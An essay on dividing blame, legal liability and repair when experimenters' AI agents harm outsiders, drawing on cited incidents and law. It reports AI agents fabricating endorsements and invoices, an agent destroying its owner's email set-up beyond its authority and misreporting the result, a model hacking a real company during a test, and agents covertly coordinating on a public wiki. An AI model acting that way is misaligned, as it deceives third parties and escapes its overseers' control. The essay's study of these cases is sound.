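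In England, criminal fraud under the Fraud Act 2006 requires a person to make a false representation dishonestly, knowing that it is or might be untrue, and intending to gain money or property or cause someone else to lose it. American prosecutors must prove an intent to defraud. In both countries the prosecution must prove its case beyond reasonable doubt, but it doesn't have to show that the fraud succeeded. If Ines deliberately lied about the charity to get money, that could therefore be a crime even though the headteacher deleted the message. Carelessly failing to read the agent's emails would not be fraud. But if she read the false invoice, saw that it had worked, and let the agent send it to the next school, a prosecutor would not have much trouble proving her intent.

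## Dividing blame among model developer, scaffold builder and experimenter

Ines didn't train the model that made up the twelve schools or write the software that let it email strangers without asking. Even if she was careless, she could reasonably want the people who did to share the blame.

### A secret and a lost mailbox

In February 2026, Shapira and colleagues described a case with five possible culprits. Over two weeks, twenty AI researchers tried to break a group of agents running on the OpenClaw scaffold. One agent, Ash, belonged to a researcher, Chris, and had its own email account. Another researcher, Natalie, emailed Ash a made-up password and asked it to keep the password secret. Ash mentioned on a shared chat server that the secret existed, so Natalie asked it to delete the email containing the password.

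Ash had no tool for deleting emails. Natalie kept pressing, and the agent eventually offered to reset the whole account, which it called a "nuclear" solution. She approved this twice. Ash then wiped its own email set-up and reported that the secret was gone, but Chris could still see the message in the mailbox on the email provider's website. He had to reinstall the set-up by hand, and it had originally taken a long time to get working.

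Shapira and colleagues ask whether the fault lay with Natalie, Chris (who hadn't configured access controls), OpenClaw's developers, the company that trained the model, or the agent itself, but they leave the question open.

Natalie was entitled to ask for the deletion of her own message, but not to approve the reset of someone else's account. A stranger who approved the reset would deserve some blame, but Natalie doesn't, because the organisers had invited her to look for weaknesses.

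The people running the experiment, and not only the scaffold builder, bear some of the fault for the agent's unrestricted shell access, which let it run any command on its computer. The question suggests that OpenClaw's developers gave the agent this access, but the paper lists it among the project's own choices. The experimenters had a good reason for it and kept the agents on isolated machines. Someone who gave the same access to an agent handling strangers' email would have much less excuse.

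The model's developer contributed too, since the agents tended to satisfy whoever pressed them hardest. Shapira and colleagues think this is partly built into language models, which receive an owner's instructions and a stranger's email as the same kind of text and can't reliably distinguish who is entitled to give orders. If so, the developer can't easily fix this, but an owner can limit who can talk to the agent.

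### Cause, control, knowledge, benefit and cost

People divide blame by asking how much each party contributed to a harm, how much control it had, what it knew, what it stood to gain, and how cheaply it could have prevented the harm. For Ines's email about the twelve schools, the answers might look like this:

| | Model developer | Scaffold builder | Experimenter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution | Trained a model that invents customers | Let first messages go out without approval | Set the goal, left out an honesty rule, read nothing |
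| Control | Over the model's habits and Ines's access to it | Over the next version only | Over the whole run |
| Knowledge | How often the model makes things up | Which defaults have caused trouble before | What the site is and who uses it |
| Benefit | A few dollars in fees | None, if the software is free | Any users the lie wins |
| Cheapest precaution | Retraining, which is expensive but helps every customer | A safer default, which helps every user of the scaffold | One sentence in the prompt, which helps only this run |

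The developer shares the blame here because it knows how often its model invents endorsements, and Ines because she has control. If the developer publishes those figures, Ines can have both the knowledge and the control, so her share grows. If it withholds them and advertises the model as honest, its own share should grow instead.

A developer's control also depends on how it releases the model. Ash ran on Kimi K2.5, which anyone can download. The developer of such a model can't cut off a user who runs a private copy.

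How much each party gained is a poor guide to its share of the blame. Shapira and colleagues mention legal scholars who would use the doctrine of unjust enrichment, under which courts could make AI companies give up profits they gained unfairly at other people's expense. That might matter for a company with millions of customers, but it would recover only a few dollars from Ines's run.

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) for putting losses on whoever could have avoided them most cheaply. Who that is can depend on whether we count one run or all of them. Suppose it takes $10 of an experimenter's time to make her agent hold its first message to any stranger for approval, and $2,000 of the scaffold builder's time to make this the default. For one run, the experimenter can do it far more cheaply. But if 10,000 people use the scaffold to contact strangers,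 they would spend $100,000 in total, compared with the builder's $2,000, or 20 cents per user.

By this test the builder should bear the loss, although a volunteer who gives the software away gains least from it. It would be harsh to blame that volunteer for not doing $2,000 of unpaid work. Knowledge and control are therefore better guides to blame. Benefit and the cost of prevention are more useful for deciding who should pay, because it can make sense to make someone pay who has done nothing wrong.

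### The best case for each party

The model developer can point out that Ines accepted terms of use that forbid deception. Burgess supports this with the "Downstream Principle", which places responsibility on the last party in the chain who could have refused. Burgess argues that a model only returns text, the agent's software doesn't have to act on it, and nobody has to run the agent. On this view, a user who has accepted the terms takes the risk of everything except serious bugs.

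But the headteacher is further along the chain than Ines. He could have refused to believe the email, but that doesn't make the lie his fault. Burgess avoids blaming him by making the agent, and ultimately its owner, responsible for repairing harm to third parties. That is sensible, but it doesn't follow from anyone's position in the chain. The terms may settle who pays between Ines and the developer, but the headteacher never agreed to them.

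A tester who wants a model's safeguards off, as the UK AI Security Institute did when it measured models' full capabilities, can't put all the blame for resulting harm on the developer. But the developer knows that a model without safeguards is more dangerous than the public version, and can ask how the tester will contain it before supplying it.

The scaffold builder can rely on an open-source licence, which typically offers software "as is" and disclaims liability. The disclaimer also carries some moral weight, because the builder gave the software away, anyone could read and change it, and the builder never learned that Ines existed. But it can bind only people who use the software, and it is a weak moral defence for a builder who promotes the scaffold as safe to leave unattended or keeps a default after hearing that it causes harm.

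Ines can say she relied on a model that an expert company sold as honest, much as drivers rely on carmakers instead of testing their brakes in a laboratory. If the developer knew of a serious fault and hid it, most of the blame should move to the developer. But if the developer disclosed the fault in the documents published with the model, Ines has only the weak excuse that she didn't read them.

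### What the companies said in summer 2026

Irregular, a firm that builds hacking exercises for testing AI models, was in roughly the scaffold builder's position that summer. In the three incidents Anthropic disclosed on 30 July, Claude models were supposed to attack fictional targets on machines without internet access, but the machines had access because of what Anthropic called a "misunderstanding" with Irregular. In one exercise, Irregular's fictional company shared its name with a real website's domain. Claude Opus 4.7 broke into the real company and reached a database with several hundred rows of its data.

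Anthropic listed steps both sides could have taken, such as checking every route to the internet beforehand and watching the logs live. It also admitted that its prompt set no limits on where the model could look. It said it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", in keeping with "blameless postmortem culture". This is an engineering practice of investigating failures without looking for culprits, so that staff aren't afraid to report mistakes. The practice works well for finding causes, but Anthropic's promise to fix its tests doesn't include an offer to compensate the organisations that were harmed.

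Anthropic also described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. That places more blame on the test environment, which Irregular supplied, than on the model, which was Anthropic's alone. This is partly fair, since the prompt stated that the models had no internet access. But Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that the target was real, and attacked anyway. Anthropic later included faults in its models among the causes.

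OpenAI reported that Irregular told it about a similar incident on 29 July, and OpenAI also blamed a misconfigured test environment. According to a passage quoted by Willison (2026), a fictional target had again shared its name with a real domain. OpenAI said it would review how it handles outside testing, CyberScoop reported. OpenAI had no contractor to share the blame for the Hugging Face intrusion, and it conceded in its technical report that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

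In its statement, Irregular described "interactions" in which internet access "was unintentionally made available", but did not say who made it available (quoted in Piracy Monitor, *AI agents caught engaging in impersonation, social engineering, embedding malicious code*). It also called for "closer cooperation across the AI ecosystem" (Chan 2026, *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*). A spokesperson said the incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta were "the exact same evaluation-environment issue", but wouldn't say whether other customers had the same problem (Martin 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*).

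When the same fault affects three customers, their shared supplier is the obvious suspect, but each customer could have checked in minutes whether a supposedly sealed machine could open a web page. The UK institute was more direct about its own incident, saying publicly that "our evaluation design choices and specific configurations enabled the behaviour", at least "to some degree", ABC News reported.

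None of the four companies answered Martin's question about whether the affected organisations were considering legal action.

### A $10,000 loss

A financial loss is a fixed amount that can be divided among the parties, though blame may not be. Suppose Ines's agent falsely tells thirty schools that a coach company has lost its licence, and the company loses $10,000 in bookings. The company sues, and a court finds Ines at fault for 60% of the loss, the model developer for 25% and the scaffold builder for 15%.

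Under several liability, each party owes only its own share, so Ines owes $6,000, the developer $2,500 and the builder $1,500. Under joint and several liability, the coach company can demand the full $10,000 from any one of them, and whoever pays can then recover the other two parties' shares from those parties.

The rules give the company the same amount if it can find everyone and they can all pay. They differ when Ines disappears.

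| If nobody can find Ines | Several liability | Joint and several liability |
|---|---|---|
| Coach company receives | $4,000 | $10,000 |
| Model developer pays | $2,500 | $6,250 |
| Scaffold builder pays | $1,500 | $3,750 |
| Coach company's remaining loss | $6,000 | $0 |

The joint figures assume the court divides Ines's missing $6,000 between the developer and the builder in proportion to their shares, 25 to 15. If the builder owed only its original $1,500, the developer would pay $8,500. If the builder had no money, the developer would pay the entire $10,000, four times its share.

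The rule depends on the jurisdiction. English courts generally apply joint and several liability when several people's carelessness causes a single, indivisible loss. Some American states have abolished it, and others apply it only to parties above a certain share of fault, often half. Under such a threshold, the developer would again pay only $2,500. California keeps joint liability for financial losses but not for harms such as distress, and its AB 316 lets defendants show that others were partly at fault.

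Joint liability is easy to defend for the coach company's sake, since it had no part in the experiment and shouldn't lose $6,000 because Ines is hard to find. It is harder to justify imposing it on the scaffold builder, who could owe $10,000 for free software after a court found them only 15% at fault. The developer's position is different because Ines had an account with it, and having to cover her share would give it a reason to find her.

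### Finding the experimenter

Ines's emails carry the name of her site, so the headteacher can find her. Scott Shambaugh still doesn't know who ran MJ Rathbun. According to Chocron and colleagues, agents are no more anonymous than human wrongdoers, but different parties hold the evidence. The affected person sees the messages and the accounts that sent them. The company that supplies the model (the vendor) knows which customer paid for the text, but not what the agent did with it. Investigators can connect the two through platform records, payment trails and court orders, but they have to start again for every incident, and agents can create incidents much faster than investigators can trace them.

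The paper's planted phrase, which might be an unusual reference code, is meant to shorten the vendor's search of its logs. An authorised body notes when the agent reads the phrase, so the vendor has to search only the logs from around that time. In the paper's tests, this worked almost every time when the experimenter wasn't trying to hide.

Some people will try to hide, for example by using software to reword everything before it reaches the model. To counter this, the paper suggests planting something the agent needs for its task, such as a particular combination of topic and tone in a phone call, so that removing it would also make the agent worse at its job.

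The method works only if the agent is still running and the authority can show it text. It can't trace a model that someone runs on their own computer. Because the Rathbun experimenter switched between several companies' models, an authority might have had to ask each company. An account may also be in a false name, so finding it doesn't always identify the person.

The headteacher couldn't start such a search himself, which is reasonable because the same method could expose a whistleblower or critic who uses an agent. The paper recommends that vendors accept only authorised requests, limit how many they process, and keep a record of each for later checks.

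### Providers and deployers in the EU

The EU's AI Act assigns duties by role. A provider develops an AI system or model and puts it on the market or into use under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority. The Act has no separate category for scaffold builders.

Under the EU AI Act, companies that provide general-purpose models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, must document their models and give businesses that build on them the information they need. Providers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks, test their models against attack, and report serious incidents. The Act's main duties for deployers concern high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants. For these uses, deployers must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, and keep its logs.

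Promoting school trips isn't a high-risk use, and the Act exempts people from a deployer's duties when they use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes. But Ines may have become the provider of a new AI system by combining a model with a scaffold and running the result under her site's name. If a system deals directly with people, its provider must design it so that they know they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious. On this reading, she could owe the headteacher that information as a provider, even though she would be exempt from a deployer's duties. A court might well hesitate to apply this to a two-week hobby project.

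The Act relies on fines and orders, so people who want compensation need to use other laws. The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product. It makes manufacturers pay for certain losses from defective products, even without proof that the manufacturer was careless. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, and it covers products that reach the market after that date.

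The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. Only individuals can claim, and they can't claim for property they use exclusively for work or for data they use professionally. If a defective agent deleted a teacher's family photographs, the teacher could have a claim. The coach company couldn't claim its $10,000, and the school couldn't claim its $600 deposit, because the directive excludes purely financial losses. It doesn't cover damage to reputation either, so it excludes most of the harm that agents do with words.

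Volunteers who supply free, open-source software outside any commercial activity are exempt. But a company that builds that software into a product it sells can be liable for defects in that software. If several businesses are liable for the same damage, the directive makes them jointly and severally liable.

### The EU's questions for OpenAI and Anthropic

The European Commission is preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic over the summer's break-ins, according to a Bloomberg report summarised by Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. The investigations could open in December 2026 or be delayed until January. The Commission confirmed only that it had asked both companies for information and was assessing their replies. It can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

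The Commission's AI Office sent the requests in October. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the office found them insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said the office's first requests covered security, outside evaluation, and how companies monitor the use of their models. One question was whether models run in environments they can't escape.

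The companies may have a good defence in the Act's exemption for research, testing and development on a model before it reaches the market. Some lawyers argue that this exemption covers both incidents because they happened during tests, but Bloomberg's sources say the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

The lawyers' reading fits the wording better for a model that nobody outside the company could yet use than for one already on sale when the test took place. Timing could also cause disputes, because the duties for model providers began in August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026, after the break-ins.

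The exemption also excludes testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as trying out an AI system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation to gather data. An agent loose in Hugging Face's systems fits that definition poorly, because neither company meant its agents to leave the simulation. A deliberate field experiment like the AI Village fits much better. If the lawyers are right, someone who openly tests an agent on strangers could have duties that a company avoids when its agents reach strangers by accident.

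Irregular left the machines connected to the internet, but the duties at issue belong to companies that provide models, and it doesn't provide one.

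## Correction, repayment and apology

A fine goes to the authorities and doesn't help the people an agent misled. The headteacher may still believe that twelve local schools use Ines's site, and the school that paid her agent's false invoice for trip planners is still $90 short.

Ines may owe such people four things: the truth, restitution (giving back what she gained), compensation (making up for what they lost) and an apology. Suppose the school's office also spent an hour, worth $30, finding out that no teacher had ordered the planners.

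| Owed | After the false invoice | Does it depend on fault? |
|---|---|---|
| The truth | Tell the office that nobody ordered anything | No |
| Restitution | Return the $90 | No |
| Compensation | Pay $30 for the lost hour | Usually in law, less clearly in morality |
| Apology | Admit that she should have read the agent's messages, and change how she runs it | Yes, although she can express regret without being at fault |

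If someone gives a stranger directions in good faith and then realises they were wrong, she should call after him while he is still in sight. She did nothing wrong, but he is about to walk the wrong way because of her, and stopping him takes almost no effort. Ines is in the same position when she finds a false claim in the log. The legal duty to correct mainly protects people who are about to do business with the speaker, but the moral duty is wider.

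Compensation is harder, because the law usually leaves a loss with whoever suffered it if nobody was at fault. But an experimenter exposes other people to a risk in order to learn something. Germany requires the sponsors of drug trials to buy insurance that pays injured patients even when nobody is liable, and those patients, unlike the schools, agreed to take part. So if Ines was careful but her agent still costs a school its $600 deposit by inventing a lost licence, she ought to pay, even if no court would make her. The argument is weaker if paying would ruin her, because that would be out of proportion to anything she did, but she should think about such losses before choosing how many schools to contact.

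### Why innocent people have to give money back

In *Kelly v Solari* (1841), an insurance company paid a widow about £200 on her late husband's life policy. The policy had lapsed because he had missed a premium, which the directors said they had forgotten. The English court held that the company could recover money paid by a genuine mistake, even if the company had been careless and the widow had done nothing wrong.

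Lawyers call this area of law unjust enrichment. A claimant has to show that the defendant gained something at the claimant's expense, and that there is a recognised reason for reversing the gain, such as a mistaken payment. Fault doesn't matter because restitution isn't a punishment and ordinarily doesn't leave the defendant worse off than before the gain. If Ines returns the $90, she has as much money as she had before the invoice.

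The main defence follows from this. If a person has innocently spent the money in a way they otherwise wouldn't have, repaying it could leave them worse off, so courts may excuse them to that extent. If the agent spent the $90 on adverts before Ines looked at the account, she could try this defence, but a court might well be unsympathetic because her agent obtained the money with a false invoice and spent it on her project. If she had read the log and then spent the money herself, she would have no defence.

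Restitution covers only what Ines gained. The school that cancelled its trip lost $600, but none of that money went to her, so the school would need compensation instead. Experimenters often gain knowledge rather than money. They can't give knowledge back, so the closest they can come to restitution is not using it.

### Debriefing and the Menlo Report

The American Psychological Association's ethics code requires psychologists who deceive participants in an experiment to explain the deception as early as is feasible, and no later than the end of data collection. They must also let participants withdraw their data.

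A bare retraction may not be enough. In 1975 the psychologists Lee Ross, Mark Lepper and Michael Hubbard asked people to tell real suicide notes from fake ones, and gave them made-up scores. Even after the researchers admitted this, people who had received high scores still thought they were better at the task. The correction worked better when the researchers also explained how first impressions can outlast the evidence for them. Ines should therefore tell the headteacher that the claim was false and how it came about. If she says "No school in the county uses the site, and the AI agent made up the number", he has less reason to suspect that the claim was partly true.

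*The Menlo Report* (Dittrich, Kenneally and colleagues, 2012) adapts the ethics of medical and psychological research to research on computers and networks. It comes closer to Ines's situation because it covers harm that researchers didn't intend, and harm to people they weren't studying. It advises researchers to prepare before they start, with procedures for limiting such harm and a list of whom to notify. If they can't reach everyone affected, they may be able to notify a service provider who can act for them, much as the UK AI Security Institute worked with GitHub to alert the users its agents had dealt with.

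For Ines, debriefing would mean writing to everyone the agent misled. The Menlo Report would also have her save each school's contact details outside the agent's notes before the run, and decide who writes to the schools if she falls ill. Neither practice lets her wait until the end of the two weeks to write. A psychologist can delay a debriefing because she chose the false statement and judged beforehand how it might affect people. Ines can't, because she didn't choose the agent's false statements and a school might act on one as soon as the next day.

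Late notice delays correction, because the people who run a wiki can't clean up edits they don't know about. OpenAI's agents provided a recent example. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* that the agents left more than 15,000 edits on DseWiki, a German programming wiki, in May and June 2026, and that nobody detected them until late August. OpenAI has acknowledged that its agents used the wiki to coordinate, but Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board* that the company stayed quiet about this for weeks.

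### The Zurich comments on Reddit

The two best-documented attempts at repair in this area both followed deceptions that researchers had planned.

In November 2024, a team linked to the University of Zurich began posting AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with 3.8 million users, where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The team wanted to know how persuasive language models are when people don't know they are talking to one. A separate model inferred users' age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their old posts to help tailor the comments to them. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reproduces that model's instructions, which falsely stated that the users had given informed consent.

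The accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. Ho (2025) reports in *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum* that the researchers started with 34 accounts, but shadow bans soon made 21 of them invisible to other users. The moderators estimated that the accounts posted about 1,700 comments and The Decoder reported 1,783, but the archive the moderators later released contains 1,532. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analyses that archive and finds that 42.9% of the comments claimed a personal identity, such as a profession or an experience.

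In April 2024, the university's ethics committee gave the team non-binding advice to justify its approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules. The researchers first contacted the moderators on 17 March 2025, after the experiment had ended, and offered to debrief the forum. According to The Atlantic's *‘The Worst Internet-Research Ethics Violation I Have Ever Seen’* (2025), the moderators asked the researchers to apologise and not to publish, but the researchers refused both requests.

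The moderators also complained to the university. The Week's *Secret AI experiment on Reddit accused of ethical violations* lists their demands: no publication, disciplinary action and a public apology. The university gave the principal investigator a formal warning but declined to block publication, calling the risks minimal and the insights important. On 26 April, forty days after the first contact, the moderators themselves told the forum about the experiment.

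Their post included a note from the researchers, quoted in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI comments, but said the topic was so important that the study was crucial "even if it meant disobeying the rules". Reddit's chief legal officer called the study "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and announced formal legal demands. Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning* (2025) reports that by 29 April the researchers had decided not to publish and the university had promised a stricter review process that would involve online communities beforehand.

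The university later said that the lead researcher had left in September 2024, before the study began, and that the researchers were therefore responsible. Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries* also reports that the researchers eventually issued a "full and deeply felt apology".

The researchers deserve some credit for offering to debrief people. But for forty days, while the two sides argued about apologies and publication, a user who had changed their mind because of an invented survivor's story didn't know it was invented. Users should have been told the truth even without an agreement on those issues.

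By not publishing, the researchers gave up the main thing they had gained, which was the closest they could come to restitution. But it also means other scientists can't properly check their preliminary finding that the AI comments persuaded people far better than most humans do. The released archive doesn't help much, because it doesn't record which model or experimental condition produced each comment.

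### The Minnesota patches

In August 2020, researchers at the University of Minnesota submitted faulty changes, or patches, to Linux, the operating system that runs most of the world's servers. They wanted to see whether the volunteers and professionals who maintain its core, the kernel, would notice these "hypocrite commits", which seemed to fix a bug but introduced a weakness. According to Slashdot's *Linux Stops Reverting Most University of Minnesota Patches, Admits Good Faith*, they used two accounts with false identities. The University of Minnesota's *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021) confirms that the study had four patches, one of which turned out to be valid, and that none got past review.

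The dispute escalated in April 2021, when the same group sent the maintainers some poor patches from a different project. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, suspected another experiment, stopped accepting the university's contributions and began removing 190 of its earlier patches for re-examination. The Linux Foundation's technical board soon concluded that the group had apparently sent the April patches in good faith. After the earlier deception, the researchers could no longer count on the maintainers to believe that bad code was an honest mistake.

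On 24 April 2021 the three University of Minnesota researchers published *An open letter to the Linux community*. They admitted that they hadn't asked permission because the maintainers would then have looked out for the patches. They acknowledged wasting reviewers' effort, apologised "unconditionally", and promised to consult communities before future studies. The letter also listed many points in their defence, and It's FOSS complained that it offered a lot of explanation instead of a quick apology.

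Kroah-Hartman replied the next day in *Re: An open letter to the Linux community* (Greg KH, 2021). He thanked the researchers for their letter and said he had nothing further to discuss until they took the actions the Linux Foundation had already required. These included fully disclosing the patches and withdrawing the paper, and the researchers did both within days.

This was a cold but reasonable reply to a fairly good apology. The maintainers couldn't tell from a letter whether other code was safe, and a complete list of patches was much more useful for judging that.

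### What carries over to accidents

In both studies, the researchers meant to deceive. The Zurich team read every comment before posting it, including those that claimed false identities, and the Minnesota team wrote the faulty patches to get past reviewers. Ines didn't choose to deceive anyone, so she has less to apologise for, and "I'm sorry I lied to you" would be untrue. If she was careless, she should apologise for that.

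The needs of the people affected change much less. The headteacher needs to know which statements were false, whether a person or the agent thought of them. Ines may find it harder to tell him than the Zurich researchers would have, because they knew what they had posted and she has to search her logs. Both cases also suggest asking the affected people what would help, since the moderators and the maintainers wanted specific things besides an apology.

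The demand not to publish mostly doesn't apply to Ines's case. The moderators argued that publication would encourage other researchers to experiment on people without consent. That argument makes sense when researchers break the rules to get a result, because publication is their reward. After an accident, publishing the error warns other experimenters, and keeping quiet would mainly protect Ines's reputation. She should still leave out the headteacher's name and ask before quoting his replies. The Minnesota researchers had a similar concern and sought consent from the maintainers whose names the disclosed patches would reveal.

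### What an apology needs

A full apology names the wrong, accepts responsibility for it and promises to change. The Minnesota letter did all three. The Zurich team's first note named only the broken rule, defended breaking it and promised nothing. The team's later apology, as Swissinfo quotes it, expressed regret for "the discomfort that the study may have caused", which addresses how people felt about the study, not what was wrong with it. The MJ Rathbun experimenter's apology to Scott Shambaugh was similarly weak because it began with "if", which made it conditional.

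Accepting responsibility is the part that depends on fault. If Ines took every reasonable precaution, she was not careless, and saying that she was would slightly mislead the school. She can still express the regret that Williams's lorry driver feels, explain what happened and pay for the cancelled trip. Some experimenters will worry that a court could treat any apology as an admission. In England and Wales, under the Compensation Act 2006, an apology is not by itself an admission of negligence, and many American states protect at least expressions of sympathy.

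Ines can have her agent deliver her apology, but if she hasn't read the message, nobody has accepted responsibility. The agent can't commit to changing either, because Ines controls its instructions and may delete its notes. MJ Rathbun published an apology for its attack but left the attack online.

Even an apology that Ines has approved will probably work less well if it seems to come from an AI. *AI로 쓴 사과문, 받는 사람은 왜 진심을 덜 느낄까* (Lee, 2026) describes an experiment in which 546 people, mostly Chinese students, played a teacher receiving an apology from a student. They found the apology less sincere when there were signs that an AI had helped write it, and clearer signs had a larger effect. The signs explained about 14% of the variation in how sincere people found it. Hiding the AI's help is also risky, because in a separate set of thirteen experiments trust fell most when someone else revealed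 it. The recipients have already had one email from Ines's agent, and she can avoid the problem by writing the apology herself.

An anonymous apology has some value because it can name the wrong and tell the victim what happened. But accepting responsibility includes being available for questions and claims, and a victim can't hold an unknown person to a promise. Fear for one's safety may still justify anonymity. One of the Zurich researchers wrote of receiving dozens of death threats. That team had given its names to the moderators, who kept them from the public, so someone outside the team could still hold it to account. Shambaugh has no such go-between. An experimenter who fears for their safety could give their name to a lawyer or the platform, which could then pass on questions and payments.

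### The second unwanted message

People who resented the first email may also resent a correction, since they asked for neither and the correction may take longer to read. The Menlo Report notes that in phishing studies, where researchers send fake scam emails, learning about the deception may even hurt people more than the deception did, and that a review board may then excuse the researchers from debriefing them.

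That exception fits a harmless deception that is already over. A charity that believes in a false endorsement may still act on it. Suppose that reading the correction takes a minute, worth 50 cents, and that relying on the endorsement would waste two hours of staff time, worth $60. The correction is then worth sending if there is more than a 1 in 120 chance that the recipient would otherwise rely on the claim:

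0.50 / 60 = 1 / 120

The same reasoning counts against correcting everything. An AI Village agent falsely told a reviewer that it had followed his channel for years, but he has little need for another email correcting that. The unwanted thank-you message sent to Rob Pike contained no reported falsehood, so a second message would probably just have annoyed him again. If someone has asked for no more contact, Ines should write only when money, safety or somebody's reputation is at stake.

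Ines shouldn't decide alone that people would rather not know, because that conclusion also spares her some embarrassment. The Menlo Report leaves the decision to a review board, and Ines could at least ask Tomas.

### Repairing the Heifer emails

The AI Village's emails about Heifer International would have been fairly easy to correct, because only a few dozen of the agents' messages reached anyone.

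The organisers would first have to delete the false claims from the agents' notes so that the agents didn't repeat them. They could then search the outgoing mail for Heifer's name and the other invented users and testimonials, and exclude the messages that bounced. They should use the mail server's records rather than the agents' reports. If forty emails arrived and each took five minutes to check and answer, the job would take three hours and twenty minutes.

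They should write to Heifer first, since the agents used its name and it had done nothing except answer politely. The two staff members who replied should get copies of the emails, including the one that cited their Senior Director, and a chance to comment on the correction. Heifer might not want strangers to know that it turned the tool down. The correction only has to deny what the agents claimed:

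> An AI agent that we run emailed you last month about a tool for checking benefits. It claimed that Heifer International had tested and adopted the tool, but Heifer did neither. The agent made this up, and we should have read the email before it went out. We now read such messages before the agent sends them. If you spent time on the tool because of this claim, please tell us. Otherwise you don't need to reply.

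A person should sign this with their own name, and it shouldn't praise the tool or link to it. The last promise has to be true.

Some recipients may have forwarded the original email, so the organisers should also publish a short correction on the tool's page and leave it there. The organisers probably have no money to return, since the promotion isn't known to have earned any. They might owe compensation if a charity spent days evaluating the tool because of Heifer's supposed approval, or if Heifer's staff had to answer questions about the claim.

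The Village's organisers did part of this. Tekofsky published the false claims in detail and made clear that Heifer had rejected the tool, which is more than many experimenters would have done. But the article presents the emails as "(hilarious) examples" of AI behaviour. It contains no apology to Heifer or the recipients, and mentions no correction to Heifer, GiveDirectly or the journalists. The only remedy it reports, in a later update, is that the organisers have told the agents to stop sending unsolicited email. The organisers may have written to those affected privately. If they didn't, a charity worker who believed the endorsement could have learned that it was false only by coming across an article about whether AIs lie.
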